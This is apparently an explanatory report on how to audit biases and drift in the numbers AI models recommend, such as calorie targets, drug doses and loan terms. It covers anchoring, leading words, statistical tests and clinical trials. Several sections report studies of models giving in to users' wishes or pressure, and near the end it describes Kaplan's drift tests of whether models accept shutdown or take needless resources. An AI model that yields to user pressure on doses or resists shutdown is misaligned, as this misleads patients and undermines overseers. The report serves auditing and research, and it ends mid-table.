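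Sato and colleagues tested ratings by models that are now old, so we can't infer from the preference for 8 which calorie targets or doses a current model might favour. The direction of the effect can also differ between developers. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after alignment training, using their sum of two probabilities. The score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before alignment training, which makes their results less certain.

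### Leading words

A single word in a question can also change how a model compares two numbers. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested six models, now old, on 300 simple problems about two people's spending, time or activities. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The researchers asked each question neutrally and in versions that contained "more", "less" or "equal".

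The researchers measured errors separately for each direction. "More" was the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems, so a model that chose it for 71 of those would have a directional error of one-third. Even with neutral wording, the error towards "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Putting "more" in the question increased this error for most models, and putting "less" in the question increased errors towards "less". Errors towards "equal" were rare with neutral wording but reached 94% for one model when the question contained "equal".

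The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, especially in ordinary prose instead of a fixed format. The answers were words, so the study can't show how many kilocalories a leading question might add to a target, but it suggests that a model could answer yes to both "Does she need more than 2,100 kcal?" and "Does she need less than 2,100 kcal?"

### Numbers already in the prompt

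*Anchoring* means that a number someone has just seen drags their estimate towards it. To test a model for anchoring, researchers typically ask whether the answer is higher or lower than some number, and then ask for the answer itself. They do this once with a low number and once with a high one, and calculate an anchoring index:

(median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

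If a chatbot's median target is 1,750 kcal after a question about 1,400 and 2,050 kcal after a question about 2,600, the index is 300/1,200, or 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did.

In human studies the index is usually 0.4 to 0.6, according to Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They tested 11 models on questions the models were unlikely to know the answers to, collecting 100 answers per anchor for most of them. The index was lowest for two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 (0.28) and Qwen3 (0.32), and about 0.6 for several small models. Jhang cites a similar advantage for reasoning models in simulated price negotiations by Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*

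Irrelevant numbers had less effect on the better models. For example, Huang and colleagues told the models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. Such numbers clearly changed the answers to 5% of the questions for Qwen3, 13% for GPT-4o, and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

Jhang tested newer models with anchors 1.5 times too high and 1.5 times too low, presented as the output of a random-number generator. On average, the anchors barely moved the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen3-8B's answers followed the anchors almost completely, and were typically about 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, which makes an anchor less likely to affect its answers.

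A model's susceptibility to anchors may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, but unsure models were susceptible even when their answers were accurate. An audit that uses only textbook patients, about whom a model may be more confident, could therefore miss anchoring that affects the dose for an unusual patient. The auditor should also use anchors that carry no information, such as a room number, because a patient's current dose is real evidence and a model that stays close to it may be right.

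### The number the user hopes for

Alignment training rewards answers that people like, which may teach a model to agree with users too readily, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Several of the studies described here tested whether models give in to users, but none measured how far a user's wishes change a recommended dose, budget or calorie target.

Models often resist blatant requests. In one *PowerBench* (2026) prompt, a researcher with a deadline asked for help taking far more of a medicine than prescribed, and 22 of 24 models refused. Responses to a single extreme request are weak evidence of how models handle milder ones, such as asking whether a slightly higher dose would be all right.

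Models sometimes give in when a user persists. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on five increasingly forceful versions of false claims about health records. Smaller models generally gave in more often as the pressure rose, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally gave in. *MedPRESS* (2026) simulates patients who keep pressing over several turns, some of them demanding medication. It classifies the replies by safety, so it doesn't show how much a model that gave in increased the dose.

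To measure the size of the effect, an auditor can borrow from tests of opinions and facts. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) pushes a model in opposite directions on the same content and compares the answers. *BASIL* (2025) compares a belief held by the user with the same belief held by somebody else, because anyone's belief may count as evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) supplies matched sentences in which the user, a stranger or a professor favours an answer. Applied to calories, with invented results, the comparison might look like this:

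| Sentence added to the question | Target when the number is 1,500 | Target when the number is 2,700 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger told me the answer is … | 2,000 kcal | 2,150 kcal | 150 kcal |
| I'd be so pleased if the answer were … | 1,850 kcal | 2,250 kcal | 400 kcal |

The stranger's number moves the calorie target by 150 kcal, mostly through anchoring. The other 250 kcal comes from the user's wish. That wish has to be about the number alone, because a goal such as "I want to lose weight" changes the right target.

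Including the professional standard in the prompt may partly protect against sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models agreed more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicted it. An auditor can check this by adding the dietitian's formula to the prompt for both versions of the user's wish.

### Two explanations nobody has tested

The chatbots' diet plans may have been short of carbohydrate because the models learned from many articles about low-carbohydrate diets. This is plausible, but the audits didn't test it, and it can't easily explain why Dobrowolski's menus fell short of a calorie target stated in the request. Mistakes in adding up portions could explain that. An auditor could ask for menus with half their energy from carbohydrate and see whether the carbohydrate shortfall disappears. If it didn't, those articles would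 be a less likely cause.

Models may also have learned to be cautious, which would make them recommend low doses and strong parts. Caution fits the overbuilt aluminium parts but not the intravenous feeding plans, which mostly contained too much energy and potassium. Researchers could test this directly by presenting the same case once as a pharmacology exam question and once as a real patient. If the model recommended 500 mg in the exam and 400 mg for the patient, the difference would be good evidence of caution.

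### Fixes that don't reliably work

Averaging repeated answers can't remove a bias that affects every run. The scores that Sato and colleagues studied were already averages of ten answers, and they still clustered around 8. Raising the temperature spread the scores out but didn't reliably make them more accurate. Changing the scoring scale helped most, but the best scale differed between models and tasks. For Gemma's German translations, a scale of 1 to 100 raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.08 to 0.14.

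Asking for several estimates in one answer has mixed effects. When Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one, the effect of random anchors on Qwen3-8B fell by almost two-thirds, but their effect on gpt-oss-120b grew from almost nothing to a ratio of about 1.17 between the high and low answers. On probability problems, the request for weights caused the damage described earlier. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 percentage points.

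Warnings are unreliable too. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested instructions to ignore the anchor, reason step by step or reflect on the answer with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none worked well. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that instructions against bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a group of tasks that included anchoring, though the three models they tested are old. Fairness instructions in loan prompts had similarly uneven results.

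More information may work better than a warning. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found that more detailed prompts reduced most of them. Giving GPT-4 two opposing hints also helped in the 2024 anchoring study. On one question, its average answer was 10.0 without a hint, 13.5 with one hint, 8.7 with another and 10.1 with both. But opposing hints cancel only if their effects are equally strong, and a user who could choose such hints would already roughly know the answer.

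### Controls for an audit

Each suspected cause needs at least two versions of the same case that differ only in that respect.

| Possible cause | Versions to compare | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which side the question is about | The loan to take; the deposit to pay | The amounts don't add up to the price |
| Not using the standard | With the formula; without it | The bias appears only without it |
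| Favourite numbers | Small, average and large people, fully described | Targets too high for small people and too low for large ones |
| Leading words | "More than 2,100 kcal?"; "less than 2,100 kcal?" | Yes to both |
| Anchoring | A low room number; a high one | Higher targets with the high number |
| The user's wish | A number the user hopes for; the same number from a stranger | A larger shift for the user |
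| Caution | An exam question; a real patient | A lower dose for the patient |
| Earlier answers | A new conversation; the fifth question in a long one | Different targets for the same person |

The last control matters because a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78% over five turns. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change overall.

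For each case, the auditor subtracts one version's answer from the other's, as when comparing two models. Suppose a room number shifts every target by the same amount, and repeated runs of the same case have a standard deviation of 300 kcal. With 40 cases and one run of each version, the standard error of the shift is 67 kcal, so a shift of 100 kcal could easily be chance. Ten runs of each version reduce the standard error to 21 kcal, which is small enough to detect a 100 kcal shift.

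If an auditor runs eight independent controls, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three, so the auditor should check any effect on new cases. Even a confirmed effect may not explain the original bias. If a model's targets are 300 kcal too low when the prompt contains only the person's details, with no suggested number or stated wish, the cause can't be anchoring or a tendency to please the user.

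## When is a departure from the standard justified?

A model that always repeats the standard shows no bias when measured against it, but it will be wrong about everyone the standard doesn't fit. Standards describe typical cases, and good professionals adjust them. For example, Ying, Fan and colleagues point out in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) that insulin guidelines can't take full account of how patients differ.

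A *calibrated deviation* is a departure from the standard whose direction and size match a real reason to depart. If kidney disease makes a patient clear a drug at half the normal rate, halving the usual daily dose is a calibrated deviation. Cutting the dose by only 10% would be in the right direction but too small, and halving it for a patient with healthy kidneys would be an error. An audit against the usual dose would record −50% for both halved doses, although only the second is wrong.

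To tell justified departures from unjustified ones, an auditor can change one fact in a case and see whether the recommended number changes, ask experts to judge departures without telling them who made them, or compare departures with a later measurement.

### Changing one fact

The auditor sends the model two versions of a case that differ in one relevant fact, such as a patient's kidney function or a loan applicant's income. The model's number should change about as much as experts' numbers do. The auditor then changes an irrelevant fact, and the number should stay the same.

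| Version of the case | Experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Kidneys clear the drug at half the rate | 500 mg | 520 mg | 900 mg |
| Same symptoms, described anxiously | 1,000 mg | 990 mg | 850 mg |

Model B's recommended number looks perfect on the original case. But when the patient's kidneys fail, the model changes its number only a fifth as much as the experts do, and it makes a larger change when the patient sounds anxious.

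Different experts should judge each version of a case, because anyone who sees both will notice which fact changed. The drawback is that differences between the experts get mixed up with the effect of the fact. If doctors' doses for one patient have a standard deviation of 100 mg, the difference between the average doses of two panels of five has a standard error of 63 mg. That is small compared with a change of 500 mg, but it could hide a change of 100 mg unless the auditor uses many cases.

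*Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) tested whether models respond to relevant facts, using 2,015 questions about choosing a drug. Each described a patient with a complication, such as an allergy or a second medicine, that could rule out an otherwise suitable treatment. Six models that scored 93% to 96% on medical exam questions scored only 62% to 69% on these, though the complications may not explain the whole gap because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. A more direct measure is how often a model avoided the drug that the complication had ruled out, which Qwen3-8B, a small model, did only 41% of the time. Extra training on exam-style questions barely changed that figure (40%), while training on treatment decisions raised it to 62%.

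The correct answers came from a database of drugs and diseases, which may contain errors. The questions didn't cover doses, and a model that switches drugs correctly could still adjust a dose by too little.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant facts by rewriting patients' descriptions to change the patient's gender or the tone. Ten doctors and five models that are now old decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority decision on 91.7% of the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient used more emotional or colloquial language. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the rewriting often made this worse. An irrelevant detail can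 therefore push a model's recommendations in one direction and make them less consistent.

A change of tone can be relevant, because a patient who sounds more distressed may be more ill. To account for this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. The way these cases were selected partly explains the doctors' stability, but it doesn't explain the models' losses.

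*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added a sentence to partly completed medical cases, either repeating an earlier finding or stating something like "The weather is sunny today." Neither sentence added medical information, but the choice between them affected which diagnosis a model gave and whether it gave one at all. An auditor who adds a sentence about kidney disease should therefore also test an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and subtract its effect from that of the kidney disease sentence.

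The wording of the change matters too. Hambrick and colleagues followed up one of their antibiotic cases by asking, "How would you adjust this if the patient becomes anuric?" (that is, stops producing urine). The question implies that an adjustment is expected. Stating the new fact without comment in a fresh conversation shows whether the model adjusts the dose unprompted.

Changing the fact in several steps also helps, because many rules have thresholds. A model might ignore a moderate decline in kidney function and then reduce the dose too much just past a threshold. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly spread 100 invented patients across the stages of kidney disease to see how four models behaved near the boundaries where guidelines are uncertain, because overall accuracy can hide differences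 there.

### Blinded review of departures

Reviewers may judge a dose more harshly or more leniently if they know that an AI chose it. To prevent this, the auditor can collect departures from the standard by both the AI and professionals on the same cases and mix them together. Reviewers see only the case, the standard and the recommended number, and say whether they would accept it. If not, they say whether it is too high or too low and by how much.

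The auditor should rewrite all the recommendations in one format, since long explanations and neat bullet points can reveal a chatbot. The auditor can check whether this worked by asking reviewers to guess the source of each number. If half the recommendations came from the AI and reviewers guess correctly about 50% of the time, the format hid the source. The set should also include some recommendations that match the standard in cases where a good professional would depart from it. Without these, a reviewer who always preferred the standard would seem careful.

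An auditor should separate the results by direction. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the AI's upward departures but only 30% of its downward ones, and accept about 75% of the professionals' departures in both directions. The AI would then have a problem specifically with recommendations below the standard, which its overall acceptance rate of 55% wouldn't show. Small reviews can miss real differences, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 75%, an auditor needs about 150 departures from each source.

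None of the audits described here included a blinded review of departures. Some dosing studies record whether doctors accept an AI's recommendation, which is easier but less informative. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* recorded whether doctors, who decided what to prescribe, agreed with the dose that the program CURATE.AI recommended at each visit. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 752 of 760 insulin recommendations. The doctors knew the recommendations came from an AI, so the high acceptance rate could reflect good doses, deference to the software or a lack of time to question it.

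Like an expert panel, a blinded review can't reveal mistakes that all the experts share. Finding those requires a measurement.

### Comparing departures with a later measurement

Suppose an AI sets calorie targets for four people, and researchers later measure how much energy each needs. The table shows how far the AI's target and the measured need were from the dietitian's formula.

| Person | AI minus standard | Measured need minus standard |
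|---|---|---|
| A | −200 kcal | −180 kcal |
| B | −100 kcal | −110 kcal |
| C | +100 kcal | +90 kcal |
| D | +200 kcal | +200 kcal |

The auditor fits a straight line to these points, where y is the measured need:

y − standard = intercept + slope × (AI − standard)

Both columns average zero, so the intercept is zero and the slope is the sum of the products of the two columns (96,000) divided by the sum of the squares of the AI's departures (100,000), which is 0.96. When the AI departed from the formula by 100 kcal, the person's need differed from the formula by 96 kcal on average, so the departures were almost exactly the right size.

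The AI's typical error against the measured needs is 12 kcal, and the formula's is 152 kcal. But an audit against the formula alone would make the AI look unreliable, because its limits of agreement with the formula would be about ±358 kcal. A model that repeated the formula would agree with it perfectly, so the audit would rate that model above the AI.

If the AI gives each person 300 kcal less, its departures become −500, −400, −200 and −100. The slope is still 0.96, because the AI still correctly distinguishes people who need more from people who need less. The intercept becomes +288 kcal (not exactly 300, because the slope isn't exactly 1), and its positive sign means the AI's numbers are too low. The typical error is now 300 kcal, about twice the formula's, so users would be better off with the formula until someone added 300 kcal to the AI's numbers.

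| Slope | Meaning, if the intercept is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | The departures are the right size |
| 0.5 | The departures are twice as large as they should be |
| 2 | The departures are half as large as they should be |
| 0 | The departures carry no information |
| Below 0 | The departures tend to go the wrong way |

Random variation also lowers the slope. Suppose a model's average departures are exactly right and have a standard deviation of 150 kcal across cases, but repeated runs of the same case also have a standard deviation of 150 kcal. The slope for single answers is then 0.5, and averaging ten runs of each case raises it to 0.91. Someone who asks once should therefore move only half as far from the standard as the answer does, while a developer can see from the averaged slope that the model's departures are sound on average.

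Four cases can illustrate the arithmetic, but auditing a model takes more. If the AI's departures have a standard deviation of 150 kcal and measured needs scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 200 kcal, an audit of 40 people gives a 95% interval of about ±0.43 for the slope, which makes a slope of 1 hard to distinguish from 0.6. With 400 people, the interval narrows to about ±0.13.

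### Where the test comes from

Economists have used this kind of regression since 1969, when Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed it for checking forecasts. They regressed outcomes on forecasts and tested whether the intercept was 0 and the slope was 1. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) applies their test to a central bank with an official inflation target. The bank's forecasts could lean towards that target even when the evidence supports a different number, much as an AI's recommendations could lean towards a professional standard.

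That study also uses a simpler check of whether the forecast errors average zero. A forecaster can pass it and still have the wrong slope. If the AI in the example had doubled its departures, to −400, −200, +200 and +400, its errors would still average zero, but the slope would be 0.48.

Subtracting the standard from both the measured needs and the AI's numbers makes the test stricter. Large people need more calories than small ones, and any model that roughly follows the formula will reflect this. Suppose the formula's predictions have a standard deviation of 400 kcal across people, and a model adds random changes with a standard deviation of 100 kcal. If the formula's errors are unrelated to its predictions, regressing the measured needs on the model's numbers gives a slope of 0.94, which looks excellent. Regressing the measured needs' departures from the formula on the model's departures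 gives a slope of 0, which correctly shows that the changes are worthless.

The departure regression is also a test of *forecast encompassing*, which examines whether one forecast contains all the useful information in another. Setting the intercept to zero and rearranging the equation gives:

y = slope × AI + (1 − slope) × standard

The slope is therefore the best weight for the AI's number in a combined estimate. If the slope is 0.96, the best combination is 96% AI and 4% formula, and if it is 1, including the formula doesn't improve the estimate.

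Even a model with a slope of 1 may leave out important information. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) tests for this by adding another variable to the regression. If the forecast already uses that variable's information, its coefficient should be zero. In the study's simulations, forecasts that left out a useful variable could pass the basic test but fail the extended one. An auditor of drug doses could add kidney function, or the dose a pharmacist recommended. A coefficient clearly different from zero would mean that the AI's doses didn't fully reflect the information in that variable.

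An unreliable standard can make a useless model look informative, because the standard's error appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose people's calorie needs have a standard deviation of 300 kcal, and a single dietitian's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 150 kcal. A model that gives everybody the same number would then have a slope of 0.2 instead of 0. To avoid this, the auditor can use a formula fitted to similar people as the standard, or enter the AI's number and the dietitian's as separate variables.

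### An algorithm that starts a drug sooner

One algorithm in intensive care departs from both guidelines and practice. In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it, and may then add vasopressin. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

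In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an algorithm on the records of 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used reinforcement learning, which searches for the decisions that lead to the best results, judged here by survival, blood pressure and other signs of recovery. They then compared the algorithm's decisions with those doctors had made for 10,217 other patients in 227 US hospitals.

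The algorithm recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The algorithm recommended starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, which is below the guideline range, while doctors started it at a median of 0.37. These medians cover different patients, and doctors tended to reserve vasopressin for sicker people, so the difference of −0.17 is not a bias in the usual sense. A paired comparison would use only the 2,362 patients for whom the algorithm recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it. For 14% of them, the recommended and actual starts fell in the same hour.

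Patients whose treatment matched the algorithm's recommendations were less likely to die (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Simple rules, such as waiting until the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7, were associated with more deaths than the doctors' own decisions. These results suggest that the departure was in the right direction, but they come from old records of patients who were treated without the algorithm's advice.

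The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they gave equal weight to each sign of recovery. When the algorithm gave slightly less weight to later results, the odds ratio became 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of matching the algorithm and the chance of death by about 46%. An increase of about 27% in both would be enough to move the upper end of the interval to no benefit. The data didn't include the infection's source or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly matter that much. In one of the study's checks, matching the algorithm didn't predict whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. This is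 little reassurance, because how sick a patient was wouldn't predict that either.

Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a smaller effect, with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors, therefore advises caution about the larger benefit. But those trials tested whether to use the drugs, not the algorithm's timing. In the VANISH trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, and fewer patients needed kidney replacement therapy. Starting early is therefore reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that this algorithm chooses the moment better than doctors do. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, makes the same point in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*.

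### Randomized trials of AI doses

Randomly assigning patients to AI or human dosing avoids most of these problems. Ying and colleagues did this with 149 people with type 2 diabetes in Chinese hospitals. For five days, one group received insulin doses that an AI system recommended and doctors checked, and the other received doses chosen by senior doctors. Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI and 73.6% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points, was entirely above −6, the limit the researchers had set for calling the AI no worse.

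The AI group received a median of 27.2 units of insulin a day, compared with 30.2 in the doctors' group. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the doses patients were taking at the start, so the trial isn't good evidence that the AI recommends either lower or higher doses than doctors.

The trial by Ying and colleagues also can't show whether the AI's departures from the doctors' doses were justified, because nobody recorded what the doctors would have prescribed for the AI group. A better design would have a doctor and the AI each write a dose for every patient, and choose between them at random only when they differ. If they agreed on 80% of patients and the AI's dose added 5 points of time in range for the rest, an ordinary trial would show an average gain of 1 point across all patients. Ying and colleagues' interval was far too wide to detect a gain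 that small.

Measured drug levels can test a dose more directly than survival can. *From prediction to practice* describes a randomized study of 62 liver transplant patients taking tacrolimus, which prevents rejection. With algorithm-guided doses, blood levels were far from the target on 24.2% of days, compared with 38.4% under standard care. These figures combine high and low levels, so they show better accuracy but not whether either method was biased toward doses that were too high or too low.

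Such trials are still rare and small. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomized trials up to July 2026 and found seven, one with six participants. In a trial described in the University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026), 30 people either followed an algorithm's weekly insulin advice or managed their own doses. Those who followed the algorithm increased their time in the safe blood sugar range from 54.1% to 75.3%, but the trial didn't compare the algorithm with doctors. For drugs whose safe and harmful doses are close together, *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* found that most studies measured how well an AI predicted doses, not whether patients did better.

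### Outcomes nobody sees

Without randomization, an auditor sees only what happened after the dose a patient received. If the AI recommended 5 mg and the doctor gave 10 mg, the patient's recovery doesn't show what 5 mg would have done. Restricting the audit to patients who received the AI's dose can also bias the results, because doctors choose doses partly by how ill patients are.

Suppose 100 patients have mild shock and 100 have severe shock, and that 10% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe cases die whatever dose they receive. Doctors match the AI's low dose for 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones.

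| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the AI's | 80 | 20 | 18 of 100 |
| Dose didn't match | 20 | 80 | 42 of 100 |

Following the AI has no effect on the death rate, but appears to more than halve it. Comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe cases removes this apparent benefit, but only if the records show who was severely ill. Confounding by severity is a realistic concern for vasopressin, since *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), concludes that the severity of the shock affects outcomes more than fixed time limits for starting the drug.

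Lenders face the same difficulty with rejected applicants. The interest rate can also change the risk of default it is supposed to reflect. On a 30-year loan of $200,000, raising the rate from 6% to 9% adds about $410 to the monthly payment. Some borrowers who could have afforded the lower payment will default on the higher one, and their defaults will make the higher rate look justified.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses this problem for forecasts that influence the events they predict, and derives how this influence changes the intercept and slope of Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression. Doses can create a similar distortion. Suppose an AI's starting doses are random departures from the standard, and doctors then move each patient only halfway from the AI's dose to the right one. If an auditor treats the final dose as the patient's true need, the slope will be 0.5, even though the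 AI's departures carried no information. The auditor should choose a measurement that the recommendation can't affect, such as energy use recorded before a person starts the diet.

### When the explanation isn't the cause

A model's written reason for a departure may be medically sound even if it didn't produce the number. Claude's low meropenem dose, for example, didn't follow from the equations in its answer. When Hambrick and colleagues asked the systems to explain their doses, some answers contained a different dose. Blinded reviewers should therefore judge the number before they read the explanation, because a persuasive argument could lead them to accept a bad dose.

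An auditor can also test a model's explanation by changing a fact. If the model recommends half the usual dose and gives kidney disease as the reason, the auditor can submit the same patient with healthy kidneys several times, each in a new conversation. A return to the usual dose supports the explanation, but if the model still recommends half, kidney disease wasn't the reason.

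## How can an auditor tell that a model's numbers have drifted?

Suppose a calorie app's targets averaged 50 kcal below the standard in January and 170 kcal below it in July. The model may have changed, or the developer may have changed the app's settings or instructions. The app may also have attracted different users, or the profession may have revised its standard. Only the first two count as *drift*, which is a change over time in the numbers a model gives for the same cases, unless a revised standard explains the change.

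### Fixed cases beside live ones

To tell these causes apart, the auditor keeps a fixed set of test cases, sends them to the app on a schedule, and scores the answers against each dated version of the standard. The auditor also scores a sample of live cases against whichever standard is in force. The results might look like this, with each figure showing the bias in kcal:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
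| Fixed cases, January's standard | −50 | −80 |
| Fixed cases, July's standard | −90 | −120 |
| Live cases, standard in force | −50 | −170 |

The app's targets for the same people fell by 30 kcal against the same standard, which is drift. July's standard is 40 kcal higher than January's for these people, so the revision accounts for another −40 kcal. The bias for live users changed by −120 kcal in total. If drift and the revision affected live users as much as the test cases, the remaining −50 kcal comes from a change in the mix of users. For example, the app may have gained more large users, whose targets were always too low.

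Keeping both versions of the standard also prevents false reports of drift. If the app had adopted the revised standard, its targets would have risen by 40 kcal, and an auditor who had only January's standard would have reported this correct change as drift.

To find out whether a shift comes from the model or from the app's settings, the auditor can send the fixed cases through both the app and the model's API, the interface that programmers use. The auditor keeps the API instructions and settings the same every time. A shift in both sets of results points to the model or the provider's servers, while a shift in the app alone points to its settings or instructions.

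Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case where the second route would have shown nothing. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic found three causes, none of which affected the API. It had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. On one evaluation, that instruction lowered two models' scores by 3%. The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

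The auditor's own tools can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for AI judges that grade another model's answers. Its method is to have the current judge rescore a small set of human-labelled answers. If the scores change, the judge has changed. An auditor of calorie targets can check the software that extracts numbers from replies in the same way, by storing every reply and running the current software on the replies from January.

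### Changes that the average hides

Using the same cases every week makes small changes easier to detect, because the differences between cases stay the same and only run-to-run variation can move the average unless the model changes. If repeated answers to the same case have a standard deviation of 300 kcal, running each of 45 cases five times gives a weekly average with a standard error of 300/√225, or 20 kcal. At five cents a run, this costs about $11 a week.

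The average can stay the same while individual answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates that usually improved overall scores but also turned some right answers wrong. For example, on a word problem about a teacher's earnings, the older version of Qwen gave the correct answer of $7,425 and the newer one gave $2,925.

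An auditor can detect changes that cancel out in the average by squaring the change in each case's mean target between two dates, then averaging the squares. With five runs per date and no real change, the result should be about 36,000 kcal² (twice the run variance of 90,000, divided by five). If half the targets rose by 200 kcal and half fell by 200, the average target would stay the same, but the mean square would rise to about 76,000. With 45 cases, chance alone would almost never produce so large an increase.

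The fixed set also has to include the patients for whom a change would be most dangerous, such as people with failing kidneys. The cases should stay private, since a developer who knows them could tune the model to them.

### Checking the instrument before using it

When an audit finds no drift, the reader needs to know how much drift it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposes treating drift tests like laboratory scales. A technician checks a scale against itself and against known weights, and states the smallest difference it can detect.

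Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on dispositions such as whether a model would accept being switched off or take resources it didn't need. Kaplan asked 30 questions about each of these two dispositions, wording each question six ways, and another AI model classified the answers.

A *null test* compares a model version with itself. Each of the 40 versions answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero for two versions, the number expected by chance.

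Kaplan made changes of known strength by training copies of each model on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful from none to all. Kaplan also trained the comparison copy, using only correct answers, because any extra training can change a model.

Kaplan used the noise to calculate the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. When the test detected no drift, Kaplan reported the largest change within the 90% interval.

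Kaplan measured dispositions, not doses or calories, so applying the method to recommended numbers means adapting it. For the 45 calorie cases, the null test would compare two full sets of answers collected in the same week. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 28 kcal, so the minimum detectable drift between two single weeks is 79 kcal. Detecting a 30 kcal shift from only two audits would take about 35 runs of each case per audit.

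If two audits differ by 5 kcal, the 90% interval for the change runs from −42 to +52 kcal. The auditor should report that any change was probably no larger than 52 kcal, a figure readers can compare with the equivalence margin.

An outside auditor can't retrain a closed model, but can prompt it to recommend 50 kcal less than it otherwise would. A working audit should find a change of roughly that size. If it doesn't, the auditor can subtract 50 kcal from stored answers and repeat the analysis. If the audit then finds the change, that would suggest the model didn't follow the instruction.

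### Reasoning can hide a change

With reasoning on, Qwen hardly seemed to change until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data, but turning reasoning off showed that the same trained copies had changed a great deal. In the table, a negative number means that a copy gave fewer well-behaved answers to the self-interest questions than the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
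|---|---|---|---|---|
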